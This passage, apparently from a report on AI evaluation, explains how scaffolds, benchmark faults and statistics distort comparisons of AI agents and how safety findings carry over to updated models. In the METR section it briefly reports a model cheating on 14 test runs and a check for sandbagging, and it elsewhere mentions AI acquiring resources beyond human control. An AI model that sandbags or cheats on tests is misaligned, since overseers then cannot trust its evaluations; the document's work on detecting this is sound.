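Some early stopping in the third column is still fixable. METR counts a failure as spurious when an agent submits unchecked work with plenty of tokens left, since the scaffold could remind the agent of its remaining budget. That is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, but a company whose product gives no such reminder should still count the failure.

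METR's two criteria for spurious behaviour also help with doubtful cases. An attentive person without subject expertise should be able to spot the problem, and it should recur in the same direction. An agent that always waits for a user's approval during an unattended test meets both criteria. One that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates how many tokens a plan will use probably has a real weakness.

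These faults can be large. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented examples. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict grader on CORE-Bench, which tests reproducing scientific results, led to one of 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. On some benchmarks, more than half of the failed runs involved tool errors.

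However, a tool error in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also counting how often the problem occurs in successful runs. If 50% of failures and 45% of successes contain a rejected tool call, the agent usually recovers, and the rejections explain little.

They also checked τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved or that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. They then used language models to judge whether each answer deserved to pass, and checked every flagged task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts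 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Faults like these distort a comparison even though they affect every model. If they make half of the tasks impossible for both A and B, a 10-point lead on the remaining tasks becomes a 5-point lead overall.

Faults can also raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one scaffold supplied with TAU-bench had test questions among the worked examples in its prompt. The researchers noticed only after finishing the runs, and dropped the scaffold from their analysis. Testers who read only failed runs would miss a fault like this.

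### Which transcripts to read

The difference between two models' scores comes entirely from the tasks that only one of them solved. If B alone solves 32 of 200 tasks on R and A alone solves 20, B leads by 12 tasks, or 6 points. Testers should read both models' runs on all 52 of these tasks. If they read only the 20 that only A solved, they can find faults that hurt B but will miss any that hurt A.

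Suppose they find that a token limit cut off B on eight of those 20 tasks. They raise the limit for both models and run everything again. B now solves those eight tasks, and no other result changes. The gain rises from 6 to 10 points, so the old limit had reduced it by two fifths.

Reading a random sample of the remaining tasks helps catch faults that stop both models. If a fault affects 5% of runs, reading 59 random runs gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. A language model can search the rest, but Kirgis and colleagues advise checking its labels against human labels on transcripts not used to write its instructions.

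### Correcting faults and rerunning

Once testers know the scores, almost any failure by the model they favour can look like bad luck. They therefore need a written rule before the first run:

- Retry a run that ended in a software or provider error, up to the same number of times for each model.
- Never retry a run only because its answer was wrong.
- If a correction changes the scaffold, the limits or the tasks, rerun every cell it could affect, including runs that passed.
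- If it changes only the grader, regrade all the saved answers from both models.
- Keep the original results.

Starace's software followed the first two points. It automatically retried runs that had crashed or never started, but not wrong answers.

A fair rerun includes the tasks that passed, because rerunning only failures raises scores through luck alone. B fails 88 of the 200 tasks on R. If testers rerun only those failures and one in eight happens to pass the second time, B gains 11 tasks, or 5.5 points, even if the correction did nothing.

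Starace departed from the stricter rule in one place. Some prompts had grown too long for the models, so partway through the study Starace made the scaffold drop the oldest tool results beyond 200,000 tokens. Only reruns of failed cells used this change, so some runs had it and others didn't. Repeating all of the thousands of runs would have been expensive. Starace lists the change among the deviations from the original plan, which lets readers take it into account.

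A correction should also stay small. OpenAI's *Prompt Migration Guide* suggests listing every instruction in an old prompt, having the new model point out ambiguities and conflicts, and then revising it. This is a good way to build scaffold b, but it is tuning. If testers do it to R after seeing B's failures, they have tuned the reference on B.

Sorting failures takes some judgement, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that testers can overestimate a model by treating real failures as spurious, or underestimate it by missing fixable ones. METR suggests that a third party read the test transcripts and confirm that every remaining failure has an explanation. It also treats a score that falls sharply after exclusions and reruns as a sign of manipulation, because a developer may want a dangerous model to look weak. In a product comparison, testers are more likely to be tempted to raise the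 new model's score.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change in Claude Code | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium in place of high | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
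| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, which developers use to call the models directly. A tester who had run Opus 4.6 through the API in a frozen reference scaffold, in February and again in late March, should therefore have seen no decline. A decline in Claude Code alone would have suggested that the fault was in the product rather than the model.

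The bug shows how a scaffold fault can look like a weaker model. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The agent therefore kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, much like the models in ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

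An ordinary benchmark would probably have missed this bug, since few test runs sit idle for an hour. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first because two unrelated experiments interfered, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. Testers can do something similar by including some runs that copy how people really use the product, with pauses.

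Engineers added the length limit while tuning the prompt for Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of testing showed no harm. After the complaints, the engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limit in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

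Both models lost the same amount, so testing them both in that version of Claude Code would have measured the gap between them correctly on that evaluation. Comparing Opus 4.7 with an Opus 4.6 score from before April 16 would have understated the improvement.

The effort setting could have caused a larger error in the other direction. In mid-March, Opus 4.6 ran at medium effort by default. By late April, the default for Opus 4.7 was "xhigh", a level above high. A tester who used the defaults on both dates would have attributed the effect of extra reasoning to the new model.

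This account comes from Anthropic itself and gives no scores for the effort change or the bug, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the complaints. Anthropic now says it will test every system prompt change on each model separately and limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

A fixed test can make a change of format look like a loss of ability. For example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and many readers took the results as proof that the model had got worse.

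One test gave GPT-4 50 easy coding problems and sent each reply unchanged to an automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% to 10%. In June, GPT-4 had begun to put its code inside formatting marks that chat windows use to display code neatly, and the judge could not run replies that contained them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test checked whether replies would run unedited, not whether the code was correct. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, which further training can change while the capability remains. Chen and colleagues added the missing check in their revised paper, and with the extra text removed, GPT-4's score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

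The correction turned a 42-point loss into an 18-point gain. The loss was far too large to be due to chance. The gain is less certain, because its 95% interval on 50 problems runs from about −1 to 37 points if one treats the two scores as independent.

The original prime-number test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all of them were. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

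Chen and colleagues then used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could often recognize those as composite.

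The prompt mattered as well. It told the model to think step by step, which the March version did and the June version mostly did not:

| Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "think step by step" | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| With "think step by step" | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |

The instruction added 24.4 points in March and almost nothing in June, so about three quarters of the drop came from an interaction between the prompt and the version. For GPT-3.5, the instruction added nothing in March and 15.8 points in June.

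A fixed scaffold can also make the old model look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on questions that require several searches, using a ready-made agent from LangChain, a software library. The score rose from 1.2% with the March version to 37.8% with a later version. In one example, the March version had found the right answer, but the agent couldn't read it because the reply didn't follow the expected format. If this happened often, much of the apparent improvement came from the later version following the format more reliably.

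Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the coding result showed no loss of ability, but they agreed that a change in behaviour can break products built on a model. For a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly, the fall from 52% to 10% was a real problem until someone added a line to strip the formatting.

### How certain is a 6-point gain?

Once the runs are sound, testers can estimate how much of B's gain might be due to chance. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing the models task by task when both have attempted the same tasks.

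For each task *i*, subtract A's result from B's, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The difference *d*ᵢ is 1 if only B solves the task, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they do equally well. Let *u* be the share of tasks that only B solves and *v* the share that only A solves. The average difference is

gain = *u* − *v*.

The square of *d*ᵢ is 1 whenever exactly one model solves the task, so the average square is *u* + *v*. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and the standard error of the gain over *n* tasks is therefore

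SE = √{[*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²] / *n*}.

On scaffold R, with 200 tasks and one run of each, *u* is 0.16 and *v* is 0.10:

SE = √[(0.26 − 0.0036) / 200] = 0.036, or 3.6 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain.

| Comparison | Only B solves | Only A solves | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on R | 16% | 10% | +6 | 3.6 | about −1 to 13 |
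| Each on its best scaffold | 19% | 9% | +10 | 3.7 | about 3 to 17 |

Treating the two scores on R as independent would give a standard error of 5.0 points. Pairing reduces this error because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both A and B, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairing requires no extra runs, but testers need results for each task, which published leaderboards don't always provide.

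The result on R is compatible with a 1-point loss, no change or a 13-point gain, so it doesn't show that B is no better than A. If the smallest difference that matters is 3 points, the result on R is inconclusive. With the best scaffolds, B is very likely better, but the lower end of the interval is 2.8 points, so the team can't quite rule out a gain too small to matter.

An interval of ±3 points on R requires

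*n* = (1.96 / 0.03)² × 0.2564 ≈ 1,100 tasks.

Few agent benchmarks are that large. At the same rates of disagreement, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would give about ±4.4 points, and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 about ±10.5. Even 1,100 tasks would be too few to show that two models differ by less than 3 points, unless the measured gain were almost exactly zero.

Testers can do a similar calculation before they start. The interval has an 80% chance of excluding zero if the true gain is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 10 points with 200 tasks. If the true gain is 6 points, testers would need about 560 tasks for the same chance.

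These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If a benchmark contains 20 bugs from one software project, a model that handles that project well will tend to solve many of them. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The remedy is to treat each project as a group and calculate the standard error from the groups' total differences.

### What repeated runs can fix

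Running every task several times reduces the noise from an agent's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty about whether these 200 tasks represent the work that matters.

The pilot in which A ran twice helps to separate the two. Suppose 13% of outcomes change when either model simply repeats the tasks, the same median rate that *What Does a Harness Buy?* found. This inconsistency then contributes 0.13 to the variance of 0.2564 on R, and the remaining 0.1264 comes from the choice of tasks. With *K* runs per task,

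SE = √[(0.1264 + 0.13 / *K*) / 200].

| Runs per task | 95% interval around the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.0 points |
| 3 | ±5.7 points |
| Unlimited | ±4.9 points |

No number of repeats would give a margin of ±3 points with these 200 tasks. Running each task three times would require about 720 tasks, or over 2,100 runs per model, while running each task once would require only 1,100 runs on different tasks. New tasks are a better use of runs when testers can get them. Repeats make sense when the benchmark is small, or when customers care whether the agent succeeds every time.

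Averaging repeated answers helps more when models are more erratic. For a paired comparison on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

Three runs of 200 tasks cover only 200 tasks, so testers should average the three results for each task before using the formula for *d*ᵢ. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to make results steadier. Doing so can change the model's average score, and it can turn random variation between runs, which repeated runs would have averaged out, into fixed differences between tasks.

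### Testing the interaction

The results don't show that B benefits more than A from a scaffold of its own, even though B's gain of 10 points is statistically significant and A's gain of 6 is not. That depends on the difference between the two gains, which is 4 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3.6² + 3.7²), or about 5 points, so the interval runs from about −6 to 14 and is easily compatible with equal gains.

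The result of the crossed runs on a and b is much clearer. B loses 6 points on a and gains 18 on b, so the interaction is 24 points. With a similar standard error of 5 points, the interval is about 14 to 34. Testers can calculate the interval more exactly from the spread of the per-task interactions, as they did for the gain.

With more models, more scaffolds or missing runs, a mixed-effects model is more convenient. It predicts the chance *p* that a given model in a given scaffold solves a given task:

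ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = baseline + model + scaffold + model–scaffold fit + ease of the task

The left side, called the log-odds, rises with the chance of success and keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The method estimates a separate "fixed" effect for each model, scaffold and pairing. It treats each task's ease as a random draw, so that repeated failures on one hard task don't count as independent. The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects.

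To test the interaction, testers estimate the equation with and without the fit term. If including the term improves the predictions by more than chance would, the scaffolds help some models more than others. Starace used this test to find that the scaffold's effect differed between models (p < 0.0001). The result held when Starace excluded the runs affected by the software defect, and again when the analysis included only the questions that every pairing had completed at least once.

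The log-odds scale can hide an interaction that matters to a user. If a scaffold raises one model's success rate from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%, the gains are almost the same size in log-odds, but they are 10 and 3 percentage points in tasks solved. The interaction in the equation would be close to zero, even though the scaffold narrowed the gap between the models by 7 points. Testers should report the interaction in percentage points too.

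### Writing up the result

An accurate statement for the invented update would be: "On the reference scaffold, B's solve rate on 200 tasks was 6 points higher than A's (95% interval −1 to 13). With the best scaffold found for each model, B's solve rate was 10 points higher (3 to 17). On the scaffold tuned on A, it was 6 points lower." The reporting table can include the versions, limits and tuning history.

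The comparison should come with a fault log that has one line for each fault, listing the cells affected, the number of runs for each model, the correction, and the gain before and after it. For example, if the token limit had cut off B on eight tasks, the line would show that the gain on R was 6 points before the correction and 10 after. A reader who disagrees with the correction can then use the uncorrected figure.

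## Deciding whether earlier safety evidence still covers the updated model

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may test it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Suppose the tests find that model A lacks this capability, and the developer then trains model B. Someone has to decide whether the finding on A still covers B or the safety tests must be repeated. Full testing takes weeks and new versions come out often, so nobody wants to repeat it for a trivial change. But the decision usually depends on comparing A and B, and the scaffold can distort that comparison.

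Suppose the 200 tasks in the invented update are hacking tasks, and the safety team has set a warning level of 65%, above which a model needs extra safeguards. Model A scored 60% in its best scaffold, so it passed.

### Two errors with different costs

If the team reuses scaffold a, B scores 54%. B looks slightly less dangerous than A, so the team applies the old finding to B and releases it without the safeguards. But B solves 70% of the tasks in scaffold b, which an outsider could also build, so reusing the old scaffold has led the team to a false finding of no change.

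The opposite error arises when only the successor gets a new scaffold. Suppose a general improvement to the scaffold would lift both models from 60% to 70%, but the team tries it only on B. The team concludes that training made B more dangerous, delays the release and looks for the cause in the training data. B does need safeguards, but because of the new scaffold rather than its training. A, which is still on sale, can also reach 70% with that scaffold, and nobody has added safeguards to it.

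False alarms can be expensive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet that threshold. Still, a false alarm mostly wastes time and money, while a missed capability could lead to harm that nobody can undo, especially if people have already downloaded the model.

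Let *p* be the probability that B has the dangerous capability, *H* the expected harm from missing it, and *D* the cost of unnecessary retesting. Retesting is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a miss is 19 times as costly as an unnecessary retest, the team should retest whenever *p* is above 5%.

A poor scaffold matters here because it makes a negative result less informative. Suppose the team initially puts *p* at 10%, and the test never gives a false positive. In a suitable scaffold, the test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is there. A negative result then lowers *p* to

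(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%,

and the old finding can stand. If a misfitting scaffold detects the capability only 40% of the time, a negative result lowers *p* only to 6.3%, so the team should keep testing. The two test reports could look identical.

### Which runs support which claim

"The earlier evidence still applies" can mean several things, and each needs different runs.

| Claim | What the tester needs | Result in the invented update |
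|---|---|---|
| B is below the warning level | B's best score plus a margin for untried tuning, compared with 65% | False: 70% |
| B is no more capable than A | B's best score plus the same margin, compared with A's best score | False: 70% against 60% |
| The training change caused the gain | Both models in one fixed scaffold, preferably repeated in a second | Not established: +6 points on R, but the interval includes zero |
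| The deployed system is unchanged | Both models in the deployed scaffold, with its tools, limits and safeguards | False: 60% to 54% if the company keeps scaffold a |

The last claim covers only people who use the product as shipped, not an attacker who reaches the model through the API and builds a different scaffold around it.

The second claim is harder to prove than it looks. As before, C is the score a model could reach in the best possible scaffold, and L is the best score that testers have found. To show that B's ceiling is no higher than A's, testers need a margin *m* large enough that

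C(B) ≤ L(B) + *m* ≤ L(A) ≤ C(A).

Only B needs a margin, because any untried tuning for A would raise A's ceiling and make the claim safer. But if the two models have the same best score, the middle inequality holds only when *m* is zero, which would mean that nobody could improve B's scaffold. So even if B is no more capable than A, tests will rarely prove it unless B scores clearly lower. A developer usually has to rely on the first claim, which is easier to support if the old model was far below the warning level.

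The size of the margin *m* is partly guesswork. If successive rounds of tuning added 4, 2 and 1 points, the pattern suggests that about one more point is available. But a flat curve may only show that one tuning method has reached its limit. For example, a tester who had tried only the two weaker of Park and colleagues' automatic methods on Claude Opus 4.6 might have set the margin at 2 points and missed the third method's gain of 9. The tester should therefore base the margin on gains from different methods and add an allowance for chance.

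### When a new scaffold reopens the finding on the old model

If a new scaffold raises B's score, it may also raise A's, and the old safety finding may then be wrong even though A hasn't changed. Claude Opus 5 achieved a near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 in the Strands Agents scaffold, though probably on different games from the official test. This suggests how far an existing model's apparent ability might move without further training.

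The direct check is to run A in B's best scaffold. In the invented update, A scores 52% there, so the finding on A still holds. If A had scored 66%, it would have crossed the warning level too, and the team would need to add safeguards to both models.

A team with several old models can't retest them all whenever someone improves a scaffold. It makes sense to start with models that people can still use and that scored fewer points below the warning level than another model gained from the scaffold. A was 5 points below the level, and B scored 14 points higher on b than on R, so A would be among the first to retest. A model that the developer has withdrawn and kept secure can wait, unless the team still uses it as the reference for judging newer models.

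The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* has a rule for that last situation. The chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can voluntarily use to comply with the AI Act. The rule lets a signatory reduce some of its duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the reference model no longer qualifies as safe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

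Signatories must also update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification no longer holds. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power at run time, new integrations into AI systems and materially better evaluation methods. A greatly improved scaffold could fall under several of these, although the chapter doesn't list scaffold changes by name.

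### METR's judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR had to decide whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental step beyond GPT-5, and so covered by an earlier safety judgment. METR had judged that such steps were unlikely to create two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and keep itself running without human control. "Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes in architecture or in what the model can access.

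It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged the update a low-risk incremental improvement. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models similarly, so the comparison is more precise than the interval suggests.

The main result came from METR's default long-horizon agency scaffold. OpenAI's interface for the new model couldn't return several alternative replies to one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest so far, but found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

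METR also tried Codex and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimated horizon in Codex was below one hour. This was not a fair comparison of scaffolds, because these runs used a slightly different set of tasks and METR had spent much less time improving the compaction scaffold. Even so, a tester who mixed scaffolds by comparing the new model in Codex with GPT-5's published figure would have misleadingly reported that the horizon had more than halved.

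Several other checks looked for ways in which the test might have underestimated the new model:

- METR read failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Without them, the new model's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same proportion, 28%, so these faults had not distorted the comparison.
- METR had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting them as successes gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. With the seven tasks removed as well, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours.
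- It looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning. It found none, but calls this evidence weak.
- On two long software projects scored by hand, the new model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt got noticeably further.

METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might progress by April 2026 if past trends continued. Its pessimistic projection was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and it thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give less than 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too short for a model to pose either danger, partly because agents tend to do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks.

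A better scaffold could more easily change METR's projection than its judgement of today's model. For today's model to reach 20 hours, a scaffold would have to multiply its horizon by more than seven, which seems very unlikely. The projection would pass 20 hours if a better scaffold lengthened the starting horizon by half and the growth rate stayed the same.

The claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was an incremental step from GPT-5 has the smallest margin for error. On METR's old task set, o3's horizon was 94 minutes, so the step from o3 to GPT-5 multiplied the horizon by about 1.46. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max multiplied it by 1.18. If a different scaffold raised the new model's horizon about 23% more than it raised GPT-5's, the second step would be as large as the first. METR didn't define "incremental" by time horizon alone, but the comparison with GPT-5 still depends much more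 on scaffold fit than the conclusion about danger does.

The judgement also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. This matters because METR did not have time to search for the best scaffold itself. It received its first version of the model on November 4. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected the final version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

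OpenAI also had to approve the published report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. The low-risk finding is still convincing because the measured horizon was so far from the danger level. A model closer to that level would need a more thorough search for scaffolds and independent checks of the developer's assurances.

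### What the rules require on elicitation

The European Commission's chapter has the most specific requirements. Signatories promise state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computing power at run time. At a minimum, their elicitation must match both what relevant misusers could achieve and how the model is expected to be used, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

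The requirement that signatories do both is important. The expected scaffold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was presumably Codex, where METR's estimate was less than half its main result. Testing only the expected use would have badly underestimated what someone could get from the model with a different scaffold.

Signatories must also include a safety margin for possible under-elicitation, but the chapter doesn't specify its size. It calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took about half that time.

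Anthropic, by contrast, has made its testing rules less specific. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the original policy told evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer between current models and a danger threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The current version, from July 2026, has no rule on elicitation or on which scaffold to use. Anthropic promises only to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds.

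Anthropic dropped the figures because specific methods soon become outdated. A scaffold prescribed in 2023 would indeed be a poor choice now, but a policy can, without naming a scaffold, require testers to search for a suitable one and report their effort. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations under the first policy lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Outsiders can judge such gaps only if the company reports them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* makes a similar point about Anthropic's new risk reports, which still depend largely on self-reporting.

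OpenAI aims to measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. If a model might be sandbagging, the company will either use elicitation that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from AI Lab Watch, quotes the framework as treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, but notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations.

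For frequent releases, OpenAI relies on scalable evaluations that take few resources to run, and it periodically runs deeper investigations to validate them. The scalable evaluations need particular care after an update because a test that runs automatically on every new version will probably reuse an existing scaffold. Such tests are therefore the most likely to miss a capability gain because the scaffold fits the updated model poorly.

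### What the rules require on comparison with an earlier model

A developer that compares each model only with its immediate predecessor can miss how small gains add up. If each of five updates raises a score by 2 points and the developer dismisses each gain as minor, the last model scores 10 points above the one that had a full safety assessment.

OpenAI's thresholds partly avoid this by using fixed points of comparison. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For AI research, the lower threshold compares a model's contribution with the situation of OpenAI's researchers in 2024. OpenAI also compares successive models; the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline.

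Anthropic promises a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. This prevents small gains from adding up unnoticed as long as the last analysed model stays the same. But an analysis in a system card counts, so the model used for comparison can change with each release. The policy also doesn't define "significantly" or specify a scaffold for the comparison. In the invented update, whether B counts as more capable than A would depend on the scaffold.

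The European Commission sets more detailed conditions for counting a new model as similarly safe or safer. The model must create no materially different risk scenario and have no known difference from the reference model that could materially increase the risk. Its scores on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must also be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Signatories may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

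A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for the risk in question, so wrongly qualifying a model removes a check that might have caught the mistake. The chapter's general rules on elicitation apply to the benchmarks, but the chapter doesn't specify whether both models must run in the same scaffold. On benchmark scores alone, B would qualify on scaffold a, where it scores 54% and the earlier model scores 60%. It would fail on scaffold R, where it scores 56% and the earlier model scores 50%, and it would also fail if each model used its best scaffold.

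Requiring the same scaffold for both models wouldn't solve this, because scaffold a already meets that requirement. If the rule instead required each model's best scaffold, a developer could spend months retuning A, the old model, until it scored 72%, and B's 70% would then pass. But the original safety finding was based on A scoring 60%. If A can reach 72%, it is above the warning level itself and no longer a safe reference. An auditor should therefore compare B's best score, plus a margin, with the score A had when it was judged safe. If later tuning has raised A's score well above that, the auditor should reopen the finding on A before using it to clear B.
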